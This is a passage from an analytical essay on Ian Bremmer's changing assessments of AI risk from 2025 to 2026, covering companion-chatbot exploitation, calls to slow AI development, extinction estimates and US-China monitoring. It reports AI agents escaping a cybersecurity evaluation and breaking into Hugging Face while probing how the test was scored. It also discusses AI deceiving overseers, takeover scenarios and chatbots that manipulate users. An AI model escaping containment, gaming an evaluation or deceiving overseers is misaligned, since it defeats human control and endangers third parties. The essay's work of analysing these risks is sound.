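The later steps are conjecture. GZERO's paraphrase from Davos includes migration but doesn't explain who would move or why. Perhaps AI would eliminate outsourced office work in poorer countries and people would leave to look for something else, but that is a guess. The step from anger to weaker democracy is also doubtful, because angry voters help democracies correct themselves. Bremmer complained in August 2026 that almost nobody was governing AI, and public fury about it might finally make Congress act.

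Bremmer has also described a route to the same end that doesn't require unemployment. Bremmer (2025) argued in *Can democracy survive AI?* that algorithms increasingly predict and shape people's choices, and that this allows "centralized, unaccountable surveillance and control". At a summit in Abu Dhabi that November, he said that whoever wins in AI will largely determine "what society looks like" (GZERO Media, 2025). In 2023 he had emphasized propaganda that anyone could make, and his new emphasis on control by a few companies or governments is nearly the reverse. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a similar danger, that human-level AI concentrates the world economy so radically that it breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very large consequences.

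### AI eats its users

Top Risks 2026 ranked AI eighth, in an entry titled *AI eats its users*. Bremmer had ranked it third three years earlier. Eurasia Group expected cumulative AI-driven investment to exceed $3 trillion by 2030, and revenue would have to grow about tenfold to justify it. But businesses were adopting AI slowly, the models still produced false information, and cheaper Chinese models were good enough for many customers. Some of the leading companies also planned to go public in 2026 or 2027, and would need to show investors how they could become profitable.

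Eurasia Group predicted that some of these companies would therefore exploit their existing chatbot users by selling advertisements inside conversations, making money from personal data, offering erotica and tuning their models to keep people talking. The firm borrowed the writer Cory Doctorow's word "enshittification" for the way a platform attracts people with a good free product, locks them in and then makes it worse to extract more money from them.

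This extends the firm's earlier worry about social media. In 2023, GZERO Media's *Be very scared of AI + social media in politics* described AI as a danger when "powered by social media". In the 2026 version, the chatbot is itself the platform. A company that owns a trusted companion can send messages to its users directly, which removes the distribution problem that weakened the original forecast.

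The firm thought the new arrangement would be worse than social media in one important way, because people scrolling through a feed know they are looking at content, while someone who confides in a companion chatbot may not notice when its advice becomes advertising, particularly if the system has learned their insecurities. Eurasia Group expected companions to nudge people towards purchases and beliefs that suited the highest bidder, and young people to grow up lonelier and angrier. In a survey of 1,030 American high-school students that the firm cited, 42% said that they or their friends had used AI for companionship, and 19% for a romantic relationship. The share who had done so themselves could be much lower.

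Bremmer and Kupchan extended this argument to deliberative democracy, which they said needs citizens who can concentrate and think for themselves. They argued that AI removes much of the need to do either, and wrote that the threat was not superhuman machines but "the decline of thinking, feeling, social humans". This is one of Bremmer's clearest rankings of the two dangers, at least for the year ahead.

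The weakest evidence in this part concerns test scores. The firm noted that literacy and numeracy were falling across the West for the first time in decades, but the fall started too early for chatbots to have caused it. Scores on the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds dropped steeply in 2022, and most students sat those tests before ChatGPT came out. Phones, school closures and social media are more likely causes. AI might still make the decline worse, but researchers would have to show that separately.

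Eurasia Group's claim that AI "programs your behavior" also goes beyond the evidence. Tailoring added very little in the persuasion experiments of 2025, though conversations of a few minutes are weak evidence about a companion someone has confided in daily for a year. A better objection is that the incentive depends on what a company sells. A business that pays for a coding agent wants the work finished, so its supplier gains nothing by dragging out the conversation. If the prediction comes true, it should do so first in free chatbots supported by advertising.

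The argument began with slow business adoption of AI, which has since risen. The firm cited a Census Bureau figure of about 10% of US companies using AI to produce goods and services. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share of businesses using AI at about a quarter by December 2026, although that figure may count more kinds of use. More paying business customers should ease the pressure to exploit everyone else, but they also bring the job losses closer.

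Workers may suffer even if the money for AI runs out. Eurasia Group estimated that a crash like the one in 2000 could cut household wealth by 8% and tip the United States into recession. Bremmer's theory in Time is that employers will finally replace people with AI during a recession. A collapse in AI shares could therefore speed up the layoffs, even though it would happen because AI had disappointed investors.

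The entry does not mention disinformation, which Eurasia Group had called the most likely cause of a crisis in global democracy in 2024. The 2026 list covers Russian disinformation campaigns under a different risk, about Russia's confrontation with NATO, where the firm describes them as a social media problem and does not mention AI. The firm's priorities had clearly shifted, though it did not announce a change of mind.

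Eurasia Group pointed to China, which restricts chatbots designed to maximise engagement, as proof that governments have a choice. It said Xi Jinping regards personal chatbots as "spiritual opium". China is an awkward model for a defence of democracy, because a state that decides which chatbots are good for its citizens can also control what they say.

### Who pays

In October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (Tangermann, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, 2026). Bremmer responded on 7 October in a GZERO Media video, *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price* (2026). According to GZERO's summary, he challenged the claim that the public must accept harm because the benefits outweigh it. The video's title shifts attention from the size of the benefits to the people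 who bear the harm.

Bremmer and Kupchan had already written in January that American AI would "impose its costs on society before it delivers its promised gains". They also compared AI companies' treatment of their users to psychological experiments without clinical trials, safety monitoring or informed consent.

Altman has a point, because every useful technology hurts someone, and a rule against all harm would have stopped cars and most medicines. But a benefit to the world as a whole doesn't compensate a 23-year-old who can't find a first programming job while shareholders get rich. Altman's bargain looks much fairer if governments tax the winners and pay the losers, as they could. Without something like that, he is asking people to accept a loss so that others can gain. The bargain also makes sense only for harms a society can recover from.

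In *How AI is changing what it means to be human*, a video of 30 November, Bremmer (2026) raised two broader questions, according to GZERO's summary. The first was how far people want to integrate AI into themselves as it becomes better than they are at intellectual work, and whether they are ready for what that might do to their identities and thinking. The second was what happens to money, status and the use of time if AI frees people from productive labour.

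GZERO's word "frees" makes the end of work sound much more pleasant than it did in Time. Whether losing a job is liberating depends mostly on whether the income continues. Status is harder to replace than income, because a government can send everyone a cheque but can't easily give a former accountant the standing that came with being good at something other people needed.

GZERO directly quotes Bremmer's warning that if people ignore these questions, "we are in service to the technology". This comes close to an argument from researchers who worry about existential risk. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states look after people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, that reason weakens, and voters could gradually lose their influence without any machine rebelling. If the loss became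 permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe. Bremmer reached the subject through jobs and companion chatbots, which he had always treated as the more practical concerns.

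## Extinction warnings and the case for slowing AI, 2025 to 2026

Between 2025 and 2026 Bremmer's view on slowing AI changed much more than his view on the risk of extinction. In January 2025 Eurasia Group ranked AI eighth in Top Risks, under the title *AI Unbound*. It expected most governments to choose light regulation and international cooperation to falter, while AI's capabilities and risks kept growing. It mainly criticised governments, but later that year Bremmer interviewed two people on his television programme, GZERO World, who thought the technology itself might escape human control.

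### Kokotajlo and Hinton

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He left OpenAI in 2024 over what he saw as its neglect of safety, and he told Bremmer that technology companies were dangerously unprepared for superintelligent AI, according to GZERO Media (2025). They were discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025, in which a leading American company uses AI to automate its own research. Progress speeds up until the human staff can no longer check the work, and the newest system has goals that nobody intended. The company finds evidence of this, but a Chinese project is close behind. In one of the two endings, the company carries on anyway and the AI wipes out humanity.

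The scenario depends on a race that leaves no time for caution, and on ignorance about how to give an AI the right goals. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded that September, the hosts summarise the second point as "nobody knows how to specify what values those minds will have". Bremmer already believed in the race, which was central to his 2023 essay with Suleyman, but his view of the rest is less clear. The notes to GZERO World's *OpenAI whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo on superintelligence and existential risk of AI* call the forecast "so concerning" because Kokotajlo's team knows the research from the inside, but programme notes are written to attract listeners, so they are weak evidence of what Bremmer thinks.

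Bremmer interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, in GZERO World's *The Human Cost of AI*, broadcast in December 2025. Hinton said AI would quite likely become smarter than people within 20 years, and that there was then a significant chance it would take over. He explained that engineers understand the program that adjusts the strengths of a network's connections, but the resulting strengths depend on the data. Similarly, he said, a physicist knows why a falling leaf flutters but can't predict where it will land.

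Bremmer readily conceded an important premise, that in his experience people have little influence over anything more intelligent than themselves. But he had spent his opening monologue on jobs, and had ended it by saying that what happens next "depends less on the tech" than on what governments, companies and everyone else decide to do with it. When Hinton said that an AI might deceive people into thinking everything was fine, Bremmer answered "let's not go down that rabbit hole" and closed the interview, perhaps because he had run out of time.

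Hinton's correction of Bremmer is probably the most useful part of their conversation. Bremmer had mentioned helping someone commit suicide or build a weapon as things "we should want to program AI to avoid". Hinton called this misleading, because developers don't program such behaviour. They show the system examples and hope it learns the right lesson. He described an experiment in which researchers trained a chatbot a little further on wrong answers to simple maths problems. It retained its knowledge of the right answers, but began giving false ones on other subjects too. His example is a reason to doubt that a well-meaning developer can build a well-behaved system, which people who worry mainly about misuse tend to assume.

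Hinton did see some hope in building something like maternal care into AI, because the only obvious case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He said that technology executives instead imagine a superintelligent AI as an assistant who makes the boss look good, and he expected such an assistant to realise soon that it didn't need a boss. He argued that an AI that cared about people would not want to switch that care off, even if it could rewrite itself. But by the same reasoning, an AI that acquired slightly wrong goals would want to keep those too, so developers might have to get the goals right the first time.

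### "Increasingly convinced"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bremmer discussed the break-in in his Quick Take video of 31 August. According to GZERO Media's summary, he said he had long believed in AI's potential but now found the near-total absence of governance untenable, and he used the incident to illustrate the "paperclip problem".

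The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Steinberg dates to 2003 in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?* Someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it ends up turning everything on Earth, including people, into paperclips. It does this without hating anyone, because it needs materials and needs to stay switched on, and people get in the way of both. Almost any goal could lead to the same behaviour, because resources and survival would help achieve it. Bremmer used the phrase for a milder problem, in which an AI single-mindedly pursues one goal, with dangerous consequences that nobody intended.

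Bill Gates and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies were among those who wanted to slow AI down. "I'm increasingly convinced that they are right," Bremmer said, "but that doesn't mean it's going to happen." In his view, political leaders lacked expertise, companies would not regulate themselves, and China showed no sign of pausing. He warned that the risks were growing faster than people's ability to understand them.

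This was a real change from 2023, when he and Suleyman built their proposals on the assumption that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a pause. By August 2026 he still doubted a slowdown would happen, but increasingly thought it should.

It is less clear how much slowing he had in mind. GZERO's summary says the employees urged the US government to slow development down. Their July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked more narrowly for American support for an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone could support developing those tools without wanting to use them yet. "Increasingly convinced" also leaves his level of confidence unclear, since it could describe a move from 20% to 40% or from 60% to 90%.

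### September 2026

Eight days after the video, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to pace development together (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). He wanted outside evaluators inside the leading companies, common safety standards among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", according to the historian Ferguson (2026) in *AIpocalypse Now*.

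In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) described growing alarm inside the industry. Bremmer responded by arguing, in GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), posted on 14 September, that the risks dominating the headlines might not be the ones worth worrying about. Two days later, Bremmer (2026) published a column, *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, whose full headline adds that the answer depends on whom you ask, and when. The headline recalls his 2023 remark that it doesn't really matter which experts are right.

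The clearest ranking of these risks is in the summary of GZERO Media's video *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (18 September 2026). According to the summary, AI "probably isn’t going to end the world on its own", and the bigger risk may be that it helps humans trigger a catastrophe they can't control. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, Bremmer spoke on a panel that GZERO Media titled *The real risk of AI is how humans use it*. He had made much the same point in an earlier interview with NewsNation, saying the issue was not "that the robots are going to kill us all" but that people would use AI dangerously.

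His main example that month seems to have been biological weapons. In GZERO Media's *How AI could make the next global catastrophe easier* (2026), he and the journalist Annie Jacobsen discussed whether AI lowers the barriers to making them. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They found that help from AI made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. But the mid-2025 models they tested were far weaker than those of September 2026, and a trained biologist might benefit more from them than a novice.

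So the resignation and the extinction estimates did not noticeably change how Bremmer ranked the dangers. But "probably" covers a wide range of odds, and Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10%, might also say that AI probably won't end the world. The two men could agree on the odds and still disagree about how much attention that risk deserves.

### Slowing down without expecting extinction

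Bremmer's August and September positions mostly fit together on policy. If AI makes attacks easier, defenders need time to patch software, screen orders for dangerous biological materials and train officials. A race takes that time away, and without regulation nobody can make the racers stop. Someone could accept all of this and still think the chance of extinction is zero. The psychologist Pinker (2026) separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and Bremmer needs a similar distinction.

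However, people can see the same dangers without supporting a slowdown. Ferguson foresees an AI-enabled terrorist attack, financial crisis, pandemic and perhaps world war, which is close to Bremmer's list, but he calls the sudden enthusiasm for pacing AI "nonrational".

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to fit into Bremmer's ranking because no terrorist or hostile government directed it. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' conduct in August 2026 and found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. They went beyond what anyone had asked them to do, which makes the incident a small example of loss of control. The incident helped persuade Bremmer that AI needed governing, but two weeks later he told viewers to look past the dangers in the headlines.

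Bremmer could correctly reply that people were still responsible, because OpenAI's staff chose to run the agents and did not contain them properly. But if "how humans use it" includes carelessness by the developer, it covers every possible AI disaster, including one in which a company builds a system that kills everybody. Bremmer could then no longer use the claim that humans are the real danger to rank one AI risk above another. To keep his ranking, he has to mean deliberate misuse, and the case of the Hugging Face agents was not deliberate misuse.

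The distinction also affects what governments should slow down. If the danger is terrorists using powerful models, restricting access might be enough, and companies could keep improving the models internally. If the danger is that developers cannot control their own systems, the models are dangerous before release, so companies also have to slow training and internal use. *Pacing the Frontier* was about automated AI development, which happens inside companies. Loss of control, which Bremmer ranks as the lesser danger, is therefore a better reason than terrorism for the policy he was coming to support.

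People who put loss of control first have a stronger argument than citing one incident. A society can usually learn from an attack that misuses AI and prepare better for the next one, but it could not learn from a permanent takeover. Hinton's point about deception adds to the problem, because a system that meant to take over would behave well until it could succeed, so years of good behaviour would be little evidence of safety. And if nobody can control a superintelligent AI, it is about as dangerous in the hands of a responsible democracy as in those of a dictator.

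They also deny that the danger is remote. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028. His proposal, Plan A, would replace the race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development. The extra time would be used to learn to control the systems, spread the benefits and keep power from being concentrated in a few hands. Bremmer has worried about the last two for years, so he could support most of Plan A without accepting Kokotajlo's view of extinction.

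The evidence for this reply is weak. No one has observed an AI takeover, so the estimates are personal judgements, and an argument that treats good behaviour as uninformative is very hard to refute. The Hugging Face agents are evidence that AI systems can break out of a test and cooperate on something nobody wanted, but not that an AI wants to rule the world or would be able to.

### One year and thirty years

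People disagree partly because they have different time periods in mind. In the invented example below, AI-generated rumours have a 50% chance each year of setting off riots that kill 200 people. An AI disaster that would kill a million people has a 0.001% chance in the first year, but the yearly chance rises as the technology improves, and the total over thirty years is 2%.

| Invented harm | Expected deaths in the first year | Expected deaths over thirty years |
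|---|---|---|
| Riots | 100 | 3,000 |
| AI disaster | 10 | 20,000 |

The riots are ten times worse over one year, but the disaster is almost seven times worse over thirty. An annual forecaster and someone planning for the next generation could therefore agree on every number here and still rank the two harms in opposite orders.

The ranking reverses only because the risk grows over the longer period. If the chance of disaster stayed at 0.001% a year, the expected toll over thirty years would be only about 300 deaths, and the riots would still be worse. So the important question for Bremmer is whether the danger of losing control is rising, and in August he said the risks were growing faster than people could understand them.

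Different time horizons also can't explain every disagreement. Hubinger's 10% risk of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths in the first year, far more than any plausible estimate for election disinformation. Anyone who believes that estimate should put extinction first even in an annual list that ranks risks by likelihood and damage. Bremmer must therefore think the estimate is much too high, or that no one should set priorities by multiplying such uncertain numbers. The second position is respectable, but he would need another way to decide how much a speculative danger matters.

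### Whether talk of doom distracts

Other critics think that even Bremmer, with his limited interest in catastrophe, takes the extinction debate too seriously. They argue, as Suleyman did in 2023, that talk of doom distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Journalists have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for surveillance, fraud and lost jobs. Warnings of doom can also be good advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is.

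The best test so far gives this complaint little support. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw headlines about catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. However, the experiments measured only public opinion after a few headlines. A congressional committee has limited hearing time, so hearings on catastrophic risk leave less time for immediate harms.

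Some critics on the left now use the extinction warnings instead of dismissing them. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies should have such power over the human future. That objection is close to Bremmer's own complaint about technology companies, and it doesn't depend on how likely extinction is.

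The two sets of worries compete more over attention than over policy. Evaluators inside an AI company could look for agents that escape their tests and for models that help people make weapons. They would be less useful against political deepfakes or unemployment, which need different laws. Bremmer and Suleyman likewise argued in 2023 for different tools for different dangers.

### Monitoring between rivals

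Bremmer's 2026 proposals are international but looser than those in "The AI Power Paradox". In an "ask ian" video, he argued that oversight "can't just be the tech companies" and "can't just be the US government". According to GZERO Media, he wants governments around the world to find ways to monitor AI, tell each other about potential threats and prevent harmful uses. He compared AI to nuclear weapons and financial crises, which no country could manage alone.

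He argues against the United States acting alone because American rules would not cover much of what people use. Startups already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap and increasingly competitive. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that in early December China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If the United States paused alone for a year, Chinese companies might well catch up.

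Finance is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Banks in different countries lend to each other, so regulators have a selfish reason to pass on warnings. A dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model might give governments a similar reason. Nuclear inspectors count warheads and track uranium, which is hard to do with models that anyone can copy onto a disk. Data centres for training the largest models are much easier to find, so monitoring new training is more practical than controlling models already in circulation.

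Bremmer sees distrust as the main obstacle. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI, with no governance framework and no coordination, GZERO Media reported. By 28 September, in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), he thought the two countries appeared to be heading for confrontation instead of cooperation. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argued on Bremmer's programme in November that stronger regulation was urgent but that the race with China made it harder to slow down, according to GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026). Martin warned in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that companies' competing incentives could also make a slowdown unlikely, even after their leaders had called for one.

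Hinton was more hopeful about China. He told Bremmer that no government wants AI to take over, so if Chinese researchers learned how to prevent it, they would tell the Americans immediately, much as the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate to avoid nuclear war. This may be right about sharing a safety technique, since sharing it also makes the country that found it safer, but it is much less convincing about a slowdown, in which each side gives up an advantage and has to know that the other has done the same. Washington and Moscow signed arms treaties without trusting each other because they could count missile silos by satellite. To verify an AI slowdown, the American and Chinese governments would need to inspect each other's data centres, which neither has agreed to allow.
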